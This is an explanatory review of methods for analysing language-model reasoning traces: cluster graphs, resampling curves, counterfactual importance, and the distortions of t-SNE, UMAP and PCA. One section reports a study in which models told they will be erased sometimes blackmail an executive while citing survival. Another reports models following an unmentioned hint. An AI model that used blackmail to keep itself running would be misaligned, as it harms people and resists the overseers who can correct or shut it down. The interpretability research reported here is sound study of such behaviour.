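In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) build graphs from hidden states instead of labels. They average the hidden-state vectors in each line of a trace, then group the averages from a whole dataset into 200 clusters. Each cluster is a node, and links follow the order in which a trace visits the clusters. A cycle occurs when the trace leaves a cluster and later returns to it.

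Minegishi and colleagues compared models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces with the base models they came from. The trained models' graphs had more cycles, about five per trace, and larger diameters. A graph's diameter is the length of the shortest route between the two connected nodes that are farthest apart. Minegishi and colleagues connect the cycles with moments when a model reconsiders its earlier work.

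But a trace can return to a cluster without returning to an earlier idea. One cluster in their paper contains both "Total chairs: 22 + 66 = 88" and "Total sofas: 20 + 64 = 84". A trace with a step from another cluster between these two additions would have a cycle, even though the model never reconsidered anything.

Longer traces also produce more cycles by chance. If each line fell into one of 200 clusters at random, a trace of 10 lines would have about a 17% chance of containing a cycle, and a trace of 60 lines would have a chance of over 99.9%. With only 50 clusters, the chance for 10 lines rises to about half. Minegishi and colleagues did find more cycles with fewer clusters, and the trained models still had more than the base models at every setting they tried. But they don't adjust for the length of the traces, and reasoning models tend to write much longer ones.

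To link graph shape to accuracy, Minegishi and colleagues compare whole models rather than right and wrong traces from the same model. The 32-billion-parameter model had the highest accuracy, the most cycles per trace and the largest diameter, but larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways. There was also an exception to the pattern on AIME, a mathematics competition, where every trace from the 14-billion-parameter model contained a cycle but some from the more accurate 32-billion-parameter model did not. The researchers attribute this to the smaller model switching back and forth between languages.

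Minegishi and colleagues also compared two versions of a training dataset. Training on the newer version produced reasoning graphs with larger diameters and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. They suggest using graph measures to choose training data, but they would first need to show that these measures predict more than the length of the trace does.

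### Mistakes that never reach the answer

A graph can also show whether the final answer depends on a mistaken step, which counts of branches or cycles can't. Lee and colleagues had a language model judge the steps in mathematics and science traces, then followed the links from each mistake. In reasoning models, 79.6% of mistaken steps had no path to a final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Another 6.0% led to a right answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. Rejecting every trace that contains a mistake would therefore reject many with correct answers.

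The share of unused mistakes may be too high, because the automatic labelling misses some links. If the labelling found 80% of the true links, a path of three links would remain complete only about half the time. A mistake at the start of a broken path would look unused unless another path connected it to the answer.

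## Finding decisive steps by resampling

The links in a graph depend on how someone reads the text. Resampling tests a step's influence more directly by letting the model continue many times from each state and counting how often it reaches each final answer. The counts show where in the trace the likely outcome changed.

### From continuations to a curve

Dividing the counts at a state by the number of continuations gives an outcome distribution, which estimates how often the model would reach each answer from there. Plotting these distributions needs no projection, because the step number goes on one axis and the percentage on the other, with a line for each answer. Steps along a flat stretch barely changed the chance of each answer, while a jump points to a single step that changed it a lot.

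In the invented counts for the pens trace, the share of continuations ending in 15 went from 88% to 90%, 60% and 99%. The changes of +2, −30 and +39 points add up to 11, the difference between the first figure and the last. The same holds for any trace. If *V*(*s*) is the probability of reaching a given answer from state *s*, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ V(s_i) - V(s_{i-1}) \right] = V(s_n) - V(s_0)$$

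When a model reaches an answer 95% of the time from the question alone, its reasoning steps can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points overall. Traces on easy questions therefore rarely have a decisive step, unless the model goes wrong and recovers.

Questions with many possible answers need a measure that covers all of them at once. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions *P* and *Q*:

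$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Suppose 40% of continuations are correct before a sentence and 85% after it. If answers are classed only as right or wrong, the divergence of the later distribution from the earlier one is 0.85 ln(0.85/0.40) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.60), or about 0.43 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Swapping the two distributions gives 0.53, so results from studies that use opposite directions aren't directly comparable. The measure is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence raised or lowered accuracy. A sentence that lowers accuracy from 85% to 40% scores 0.53, compared with 0.43 for the reverse change.

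These percentages are estimates, and their standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) for *N* continuations. For the 40%, that is about 15 percentage points with 10 continuations and 5 with 100. Noise also inflates the divergence, which can't be negative. With two possible answers, two sets of continuations from identical distributions differ by about 1/*N* nats on average, or 0.1 with 10 continuations in each set and 0.01 with 100. Long traces also produce more false positives. If a researcher tests 144 sentences one at a time at the usual 5% level, about seven will look decisive even when none matters.

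### Forking tokens in GPT-3.5

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* to find forking tokens, single tokens that send a text towards a different answer. They first had GPT-3.5 write a response by always taking the most probable token. At each position, they then tried every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and drew 30 continuations from each. The outcome distribution for a position combines these branches, weighted by each token's probability.

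One question required the model to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, nearly all continuations gave the answer Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. In an arithmetic problem, the most common answer was $3,528 when the model opened a bracket to add an optional remark, and $504 when it did not.

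To find forks automatically, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far each outcome distribution was from the first one, then fitted straight segments with breaks between them to the resulting curve. They counted a trace as having a change point if the data supported at least one break nine times as strongly as none. This test can miss some forks because it uses only the distance from the first distribution. If three answers start out equally likely, a switch from certainty in the second to certainty in the third doesn't change that distance, so the curve stays flat.

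They also asked how likely the model was to leave its path. The hazard *h* of a position is the total probability of tokens that would shift the outcome distribution by more than a set amount, and the chance of reaching the end without drawing one is

$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t)$$

The paper's printed formula is one minus the product of the hazards, which would rise along the trace, although its text and plots show it falling. Small hazards accumulate quickly. At 1% per token, only 37% of runs would get through 100 tokens.

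| Task | Traces with a change point | Average chance of avoiding a large shift |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Story writing | 7% | 0.27 |

The two measures differ widely in the coin-flip row. None of the traces the model wrote had a change point, but on average the model had an 80% chance of drawing, at some point, a token that would have greatly changed the outcome distribution.

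Some of these shifts may be noise, partly because of how the method weights the samples. According to the paper, each continuation is weighted in proportion to its probability. But the model already samples likely continuations more often, so this weighting counts probability twice. A continuation with a log-probability of −20 gets about 150 times the weight of one at −25, so a few continuations out of 30 could decide the result. Weighting all the sampled continuations equally would avoid this.

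### Separating forks from noise

In *Forking Fast* (August 2026), Bigelow, Zur and colleagues tested how much of the jaggedness is noise. They resampled an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters at every token, and a reasoning model of the same size at every sentence, drawing 200 continuations per branch. The traces came from 100 multiple-choice questions. An autonomous AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

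The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of continuations sampled, as expected if the curves are stable and only the sampling is random. With 1,000 continuations, the two curves examined most closely became smooth almost everywhere but kept a few sharp jumps. Most of the wobble in a curve made from 20 or 30 samples therefore comes from sampling rather than from individual tokens.

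Neighbouring positions on a smooth stretch have similar distributions, so their samples can be pooled. Bigelow and colleagues first look for change points, then average neighbouring counts without crossing any of those points. The saving depends on how densely they sample:

| Continuations per branch | Gain when sampling every token | Gain when sampling every fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 times | 5.0 times |
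| 30 | 7.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 100 | 1.6 times | 1.0 times |

A gain of 3.3 means that 30 smoothed samples are about as accurate as 99 raw ones. For the reasoning model, the gain at 30 samples was 3.1. A study that planned 100 continuations per sentence could therefore draw 30, smooth the results and lose little overall accuracy.

The smoothing helps least at the jumps. It improved the estimates for moderate forks but did slightly worse than the raw data for the largest ones. Sampling fewer positions also increased the average error near forks, which rose with 30 continuations from 0.07 when sampling every fourth token to 0.16 when sampling every sixteenth. At that spacing, the method effectively missed the fork. Its 90% uncertainty intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used for development, so Bigelow and colleagues advise against using them.

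### What a sentence takes the place of

A jump is the difference between the outcome after a sentence and the average outcome over everything the model might have written at that point, including that sentence. Suppose the model writes sentence *S* a quarter of the time, and 85% of continuations after it are correct. If 40% of continuations from just before *S* are correct, the other sentences must lead to a correct answer only 25% of the time, since 0.25 × 85 + 0.75 × 25 = 40. The jump at *S* is therefore 45 points, although the difference between *S* and its alternatives is 60.

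The difference is larger for sentences the model almost always writes. If it writes *S* 90% of the time, the figure before *S* is at least 76.5%, so the curve can rise by no more than 8.5 points, even if every alternative leads to a wrong answer. Such a sentence is overdetermined, meaning that the text before it makes it nearly inevitable.

Bogdan and colleagues correct for this with what they call counterfactual importance. They draw 100 continuations from just before a sentence and keep only those whose next sentence has a different meaning. They then measure the divergence between the answers in these continuations and the answers in 100 continuations that include the original sentence:

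$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D\big(p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \parallel p(A)\big)$$

Here *T<sub>i</sub>* is the replacement sentence, *A′* is the final answer without the original sentence, and *A* is the final answer with it. In the example, removing the continuations that repeat *S* raises the divergence in this direction from 0.53 to 0.90 nats.

A separate program checks whether two sentences mean the same thing by converting each to a vector and comparing the vectors. Because "24 + 9 = 33" and "24 − 9 = 15" look much alike, the program might treat them as equivalent and discard an alternative that changes the answer. When the preceding text largely determines a sentence, few continuations are left after those with equivalent sentences are removed, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten.

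They applied the measure to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each. A language model sorted the sentences by function. Calculations were the most common type, at 33%, followed by recalled facts (20%), plans (16%) and expressions of doubt, including backtracking (14%).

Plans and doubts had the highest counterfactual importance among the common types of step. When importance was measured with forced answers, calculations ranked highest, since the model can repeat a number it has just written, like the 24 in the pens trace. But an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost certain.

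One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit normally takes four binary digits, so the model's reasoning initially leads towards 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13, the model writes that it will convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, 19, then rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point does not show this change, because the model has not yet done the calculation.

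The ranking of sentence types was similar in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems. But the problems were chosen to have varied outcomes, so these traces can't show how common decisive sentences are on ordinary questions.

Researchers can use the same continuations to link sentences in a graph. Bogdan and colleagues measure how much one sentence raises the chance that a sentence like a given later one will appear. In a problem about page numbers, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 32 percentage points the chance of a later sentence proposing to check every step. These links come from an experiment, but they include indirect effects that pass through the sentences in between.

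### Few decisive steps, and hard to recognise

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that decisive steps are fairly rare. They took traces from Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and drew 50 continuations after each paragraph to estimate the probability of reaching the trace's own final answer. Testing each step separately can produce false alarms, so they looked for change points along the whole curve of probabilities. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

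In one trace, the model suggests rechecking the problem set-up, and later suggests that its error may be in the coordinates of point A. Both steps begin with "Alternatively" and look like routine checks, but the first had no measurable effect on the probability of the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. Language models that tried to pick out the consequential steps by reading the traces scored above a simple baseline but well below the maximum that the noise in the data would allow. Training a model for the task helped much more on wrong responses than on right ones.

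The types of step that mattered differ somewhat from those in the earlier study. In correct responses from the smallest Qwen3 model with its thinking mode on, calculations and doubts mattered most often. Du and colleagues count steps that pass a threshold and don't remove continuations that repeat the original step, so part of the disagreement may come from how they measure importance. The result is still a reason not to assume that plans matter more than calculations in every model.

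Many traces don't have one clear turning point. With thinking on, 59% of wrong responses approached their final answer gradually, and in 24% a single step accounted for at least half of the rise. Sudden rises were more common with thinking off. However, the thinking traces had hundreds of steps, so each step tended to contain less of the solution, which by itself makes a sudden rise less likely.

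### When a deleted idea comes back

All the results so far come from resampling at points along one trace, and another trace of the same question may never pass through those points. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is too little evidence about why a model behaves as it does. They also found that removing a sentence once may not remove its idea, because the model can restate the idea a few lines later.

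Their main test casts a model as a company's AI assistant. The model reads emails revealing that an executive plans to erase it that afternoon and is having an affair. Some traces end with the model blackmailing him. These traces often include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader might easily take for the motive.

To measure what they call resilience, Macar and colleagues cut the trace just before such a sentence and let the model continue. A program searches the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, the program cuts the new text just before it and lets the model continue again. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives.

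They then recalculate counterfactual importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears. The study covered four reasoning models, with 20 blackmail traces from each and 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, lasting about one to four rounds. Removing them changed the outcome distribution by only 0.001 to 0.003 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 100 continuations. Sentences that set out a plan had much more influence.

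Part of that contrast comes from the method. A model can hardly blackmail someone without planning to, so most continuations that never mention the plan won't contain blackmail. But removing a statement about survival need not make blackmail any harder. The emails about the shutdown also stay in the prompt, so the model can still respond to the threat without writing that it wants to survive.

The result is evidence against those sentences being the cause of the blackmail, but it doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a part. Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and note that what the model represents internally may differ from what it writes.

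They also compared ways of changing a trace. Sentences expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail when they were written by hand or copied from other traces. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Changing one step and leaving the rest of the trace in place can also hide that step's influence. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that such changes had little effect, because the model can recover the answer from the other steps.

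### Influence without a fork

In another experiment in *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues looked for influence that builds up slowly. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the same model the opening sentences of the trace, and drew 100 continuations. They repeated this with longer and longer openings.

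The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small choices, including whether to reconsider. Across all their traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint.

The rising curves alone are weaker evidence about the hint's effect than they seem, because any trace that ends in a particular answer will tend to make that answer more likely as more of the trace is included. A useful control would repeat the procedure with traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If those curves rose similarly, the gradual rise would be common to wrong traces in general rather than an effect of the hint.

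### Using the answers along the way

Resampling can also help choose an answer. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) cut a trace at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", had the model continue once from each cut, and took the most common final answer. With only one continuation per cut, this gives a rough record of which answer the trace was leading to at each stage, but it can't show which step changed that answer.

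They tested seven open models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Using the most common answer instead of the one at the end of the original trace raised accuracy by up to 13.3 percentage points in 2024 and 10 points in 2025. Each competition has 30 problems, so the largest gains are four and three problems. Accuracy fell in two of the combinations they tested, by two problems in one and one problem in the other. They also write that the original answer was never right when the most common one was wrong, but accuracy couldn't have fallen without at least one such case.

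Some of the gain may come from extra computation. Hammoud and colleagues limited every call to the model to 8,192 new tokens, so if the original trace hit that limit, a continuation from halfway through got another 8,192 tokens to finish. They also compared a vote among many answers with a single answer. A fairer test would compare that vote with a vote among the same number of fresh traces, with the same limit on total length in both cases.

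In half of the experiments, the model always took its most probable token, both in the original trace and in the continuations. A continuation from any point should therefore have reproduced the rest of the original. Since the answers differed, something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt format, the length limit or small numerical errors.

Hammoud and colleagues also found that the answers varied less on problems the model got right, which could help flag doubtful answers. But models may reach a correct answer and then lose it less often than the method's gains suggest. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports that on 262 of the harder MATH problems, only nine traces from a small model gave a correct forced answer early and a wrong one at the end. The model's final accuracy was 69.8%, so these made up about one in nine of its wrong traces.

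### Influence through the text, and its price

Resampling gives good evidence of cause and effect because the model starts from the same question and earlier steps each time. If adding one sentence changes the answers by more than chance would, that sentence influenced the outcome. It does so through the text, since each continuation begins from the written words.

The curve doesn't show how the model uses those words. It would look the same whether the model worked out 24 − 9 in the pens trace or recalled the answer to a familiar puzzle. A flat stretch doesn't prove that its steps were unnecessary, because the model may write a necessary step almost every time.

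The main practical limit is cost. For short answers from GPT-3.5, analysing one trace took about a million tokens, or $2. Bogdan and colleagues' traces were much longer. If each continuation runs for about half the length of an average trace, the 14,400 continuations for one trace would total roughly 30 million tokens, and all 20 traces would need about 600 million.

A researcher can reduce the number of positions to sample by starting with every eighth sentence and then narrowing down any interval in which the distribution changes. For a trace of 144 sentences with one clear jump, that takes about 21 positions instead of 144. But it would miss a mistake that the model makes and corrects within one interval, because the distributions at both ends would look the same.

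Macar and colleagues used a different design to study how a model judges job applications. They collected 500 traces for each version of a résumé and drew one continuation from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences across traces and averaged their effects. Statements that a candidate's earlier job was more senior, for example, made a rejection more likely. A single continuation is almost no evidence of a sentence's effect in one trace, but hundreds of them can show how a kind of statement usually affects the decision.

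## Reducing many dimensions to two

Landscapes and hidden-state maps, unlike resampling curves, usually start with data in more than two dimensions. The usual methods for reducing the data to two dimensions are PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. They make different errors, most of which follow from how each method works.

### Three options fit in a triangle

Some data already fit on the page, such as the three-option paths mentioned in the first section. If *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> and *f*<sub>3</sub> are the normalised answer distances, which add up to 1, this rule places each state inside a triangle with equal sides:

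$$x = f_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} f_3, \qquad y = \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2} f_3$$

Suppose two states differ by Δ<sub>1</sub>, Δ<sub>2</sub> and Δ<sub>3</sub> in the three coordinates. These differences add up to 0, so the squared distance between the states is 2(Δ<sub>2</sub>² + Δ<sub>2</sub>Δ<sub>3</sub> + Δ<sub>3</sub>²). The squared distance on the page is half of that. Every distance therefore shrinks by the same factor, √2, so the picture preserves the relative distances between states.

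| State in the pens trace | Coordinates for 15 / 24 / 33 | Position on the page |
|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 0.32 / 0.14 / 0.54 | (0.41, 0.47) |
| After step 2 | 0.47 / 0.47 / 0.06 | (0.50, 0.05) |
| After step 3 | 0.01 / 0.59 / 0.40 | (0.79, 0.35) |

The two moves are 0.60 and 0.58 long in the original coordinates, and 0.43 and 0.41 on the page. Each side of the triangle represents one option, and a state's distance from that side is proportional to its coordinate for that option. The bottom side represents 33, the left 24 and the right 15, so the path starts nearest the left side, drops to the bottom and ends almost on the right side. The landmarks that Zhou and colleagues use lie slightly outside this plane, so labelling the sides is simpler.

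With more options, a researcher can still avoid a projection by plotting the distance to the correct option against the distance to the nearest wrong one. Both axes have a clear meaning, although the plot doesn't show which wrong option is nearest.

### PCA and the directions it drops

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. These two directions become the axes, and the method drops all the others. The result is like a shadow of the cloud of points, cast from the angle that spreads it out most.

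Two states on a PCA plot are at least as far apart in the original space as they are on the plot, because projection can shrink distances but can't increase them. Neighbours on the plot may therefore differ greatly in a direction that PCA dropped. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, give an example with ten tight groups of points, each equally far from all the others. The groups differ equally in nine directions, so a two-dimensional PCA plot captures only 2/9 (22%) of the variation between them and can't separate the ten groups, whereas t-SNE can.

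The share of variation captured by the first two components shows how much a PCA plot leaves out, but this share is automatically high for short traces. Four states span at most three dimensions, so the first two components always capture at least two thirds of their variation.

### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, tries to keep each point's neighbours close on the page. It begins by turning distances in the original space into probabilities. For points *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and *x*<sub>*j*</sub>,

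$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The software makes the width *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. That number is the t-SNE perplexity, which researchers usually set between 5 and 50. Unlike the perplexity of a language model, it does not measure how predictable a text is. Averaging the two conditional probabilities for each pair and dividing by the number of points *n* gives one probability per pair, *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> = (*p*<sub>*j*|*i*</sub> + *p*<sub>*i*|*j*</sub>)/2*n*.

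For the positions *y*<sub>*i*</sub> on the page, t-SNE uses a curve with a heavier tail, which falls more slowly at long distances:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} \left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}$$

The software then moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *P* from *Q*, the same measure that the previous section used for outcome distributions. At each round, a point moves in proportion to

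$$\sum_{j \neq i} (p_{ij} - q_{ij})\,\frac{y_j - y_i}{1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2}$$

Two points attract each other if *p*<sub>*ij*</sub> is larger than *q*<sub>*ij*</sub>, which means they are too far apart on the page, and repel each other if it is smaller. In the early rounds, most software multiplies the attraction, often by 12, to make groups form quickly. The process stops when no small move improves the arrangement. That arrangement may not be the best one, so a different starting arrangement can give a different map.

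The heavier tail exaggerates gaps. Suppose *σ* is 1 and a point has one neighbour at distance 1 and another at distance 3. The first gets about 55 times the probability of the second. If the first neighbour is also at distance 1 on the page, the second must be at distance 10.4 to give the same ratio.

The divergence also penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing unrelated points together. A pair with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.01 adds 0.23 to the total, while a pair with the two values swapped subtracts 0.02. Placing unrelated points together raises the total only indirectly, by using up probability that other pairs need.

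Left, right, up and down have no meaning on a t-SNE map. The method scores an arrangement of points only by the distances between them, so rotating or mirroring the whole map gives an equally good one. Zhou and colleagues write that the two dimensions of a landscape correspond to directions in the original answer space, which would be true of PCA but is not true of t-SNE.

### Sizes, gaps and shading

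Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, applied the method to artificial data whose structure they knew. Several of the pictures were misleading:

| What the plot showed | What the data contained |
|---|---|
| Two clusters of about the same size | One cluster was 10 times as spread out as the other |
| Three clusters at equal distances, at low t-SNE perplexity | One pair was 5 times as far apart as another |
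| Dramatic clumps, at a t-SNE perplexity of 2 | 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions |
| A ring around a small group, at a t-SNE perplexity of 50 | A round cloud with a much tighter cloud at its centre |
| Broken loops in three of five runs, at a t-SNE perplexity of 2 | One continuous knot |

The equal sizes follow from the adjustable width *σ*<sub>*i*</sub>, which expands dense regions and shrinks sparse ones. This particularly affects landscapes, because Zhou and colleagues calculate their shading from the plotted positions, after t-SNE has evened out the density. A dark patch shows that many states are close together on the page, not how tightly they were packed in the original coordinates.

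The gaps between clusters in a t-SNE map depend on both the perplexity setting and the number of points. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted three clusters of 50 points each, a perplexity of 50 showed the distances between them well, but with 200 points per cluster, none of the settings they tried did. A landscape may have more than 10,000 states, about 200 from each question. At a perplexity of 30, a state's effective neighbours could all come from its own question, so little would determine the distances between groups from different questions.

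The grouping of points is usually more reliable, provided it persists across settings. Earlier theoretical work proved that round, well-separated clusters in the data produce separate clusters in the plot. However, *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) notes that t-SNE can also generate clusters the data don't contain.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, explain why the strength of a cluster is so hard to read. Adding a constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies every term in *p*<sub>*j*|*i*</sub>, above and below the line, by the same factor:

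$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2 + C}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves a t-SNE map unchanged, because it multiplies the similarities by a factor that cancels when they are normalised. Take a dataset with distances of 1 within clusters and 3 between them. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances turns these into about 31.64 and 31.76, a difference of under 0.4%, but t-SNE still draws the same well-separated clusters. The clusters reflect some real structure, since the order of the distances hasn't changed, but the plot can't show whether they are strong or barely detectable.

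The altered dataset may need almost as many dimensions as it has points, so the result is a bigger concern for hidden states, which have thousands of dimensions, than for answer distances, which have five coordinates. In high-dimensional data, distances between points are often nearly equal, and small changes to them can then greatly alter the map. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points and produced very different maps by carefully choosing changes of no more than 1% to the squared distances.

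They also proved that t-SNE can't show an extreme outlier. However far a point is from the rest of the data, the gap between it and the other points on the plot can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of those other points (or 3.3 units, if they span less than one unit). In their experiments, the gap seldom reached even 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 records from a financial dataset, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent records in with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of them apart. A researcher using t-SNE to find a rare, strange step in a set of reasoning traces could therefore miss it.

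A single central point can distort a map more than a distant one. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at their mean. This point was closer to most of the others than they were to one another, so it became their nearest neighbour, and the two clusters disappeared from the map. Adding an average hidden state to a map as a reference point could cause the same problem by accident. It would be safer to project the data without the average first, then see whether adding it changes the map.

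Li and Mossel show that a useless map can have the best t-SNE score. If all points are equally far apart, every pair has the same *p*, so a perfect map needs the same *q* for every pair. More than three points on a page can't all be equally far apart unless they are all in the same spot. For the four equidistant hidden states in the first section, the map with the best score is therefore a single dot. In practice, the software usually stops at an arrangement that looks more informative but has a worse score.

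Any method must lose some information. Li and Mossel prove that any flat map of limited size showing random points from a high-dimensional sphere places nearly every point close to one that was far away in the original space. Two adjacent steps on a hidden-state map may therefore have little in common, even if the cluster they belong to is real.

### What agreement between projections shows

UMAP, short for uniform manifold approximation and projection, starts by linking each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours. It weights each link by how much farther away that neighbour is than the nearest one, then arranges the points by pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart. Because the weights depend on these differences in distance, a weak cluster can look as distinct as a strong one. Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP produced similar maps of a single-cell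 dataset and a version with much weaker clusters, though the clusters' positions changed. Small changes to equidistant points also altered UMAP's maps greatly, but a single central point distorted them less than it distorted t-SNE's.

PaCMAP, a third method of this kind, arranges points using pairs that are close together, moderately far apart and far apart. Zhou and colleagues say it balances small-scale and large-scale structure well. They mapped the traces of Llama-3.1-70B on AQuA with t-SNE, UMAP and PaCMAP. The shapes and densities of the clusters varied, but in all three maps the early states were widely spread and later ones moved towards the answers. Wrong traces gathered early around wrong options, while correct traces gathered around the right one only in their last fifth.

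They conclude that the patterns are not artefacts of one technique and reflect intrinsic properties of the model's reasoning. The comparison supports the claim about technique, although it covers only one model and one dataset and doesn't measure agreement numerically. It doesn't establish that the patterns are intrinsic to the model's reasoning, because all three methods used the same table of answer distances. If one very unlikely option dominates a state's coordinates, or the sentence stating the answer fills the last fifth of short traces, all three maps will show the effect.

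The three methods also share some weaknesses because they all arrange points by attraction and repulsion. PCA would be a more independent check. With five options, it reduces four dimensions to two, and the share of variation those two capture would show how much the plot leaves out.

### Orderly paths from random steps

Drawing lines between successive states adds another problem, because even a random path can look purposeful. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out what PCA does to a random walk. They were studying how a network's parameters change during training, but the mathematics applies to any path.

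As in the earlier random-walk example about directness, the squared distance between two states is roughly proportional to the number of moves between them. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the order of the states is therefore the main structure in the cloud, and PCA picks it out. After *t* of *n* steps, the walk's position along component *k* is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

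The random walk moves smoothly from one end of the first component to the other, while on the second it goes out and comes back. Plotted together, the two components form a clean arch, which a reader might mistake for a model exploring a problem, changing course and settling on an answer. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves closely matched the formula.

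In a random walk, component *k* holds 6/(π²*k*²) of the variation, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. A two-dimensional plot that captures three quarters of the variation in a path may therefore show only chance. A steady drift in one direction doesn't add much either, since in a long walk the first component follows the drift.

Not every path behaves like this. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks with a pull towards a centre:

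$$x_t = (1 - \alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

Here *ξ*<sub>*t*</sub> is the random move and *α* is the strength of the pull. At *α* = 0 the walk is free, and at *α* = 1 each state is an independent draw. Once such a walk has settled, the average cosine between successive moves in a high-dimensional space is about −*α*/2. Anderson measured a value of −0.4 from token to token, which corresponds to *α* = 0.8 and is close to independent draws. A long walk with that much pull wouldn't produce the arch, so the free random walk would be the wrong baseline for his data.

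The arch also depends on having many dimensions. A trace of 144 sentences in a space of 4,096 dimensions nominally meets this condition, though less clearly if the states vary mostly along a few directions. Five answer distances are too few to meet it.

The usual danger with a t-SNE map is a false jump. The method can break a reasoning path between two similar steps, just as it turned a continuous knot into the broken loops in the table above. *Watch R1 think with animated chains of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, animates DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with t-SNE but avoids this problem by measuring each jump by the cosine similarity between the original vectors. Zhou and colleagues instead calculate "speed", which the next section covers, from the plotted coordinates.

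### Checking a pattern before believing it

A researcher can test most patterns in a two-dimensional map with a few extra plots and calculations. The claim being tested should be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the states before step 4 form a group of their own".

1. Measure the claim in the original space. For this example, find each state's ten nearest neighbours using the full vectors, and count how many have the same step number. The probes that Sun and colleagues trained on full vectors provide a similar check on their t-SNE plots of the steps. It also helps to count how many of the ten neighbours remain among the ten nearest on the page, which gives a direct measure of projection fidelity. With 10,000 states, a random map would keep about one neighbour in a thousand.

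2. Redraw the map with at least five random seeds and several settings, for example t-SNE perplexities of 5, 30 and 100. Let each run continue until the points stop moving, because Wattenberg and colleagues found that stopping early can produce oddly pinched shapes. A group that appears at only one setting is weak evidence.

3. Shuffle the labels. To compare right and wrong traces, exchange the labels among traces of the same question, keeping all the states of a trace together. The points stay where they are, so only the colours and the measurements change. If the real difference is larger than in all of 19 shuffles, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20.

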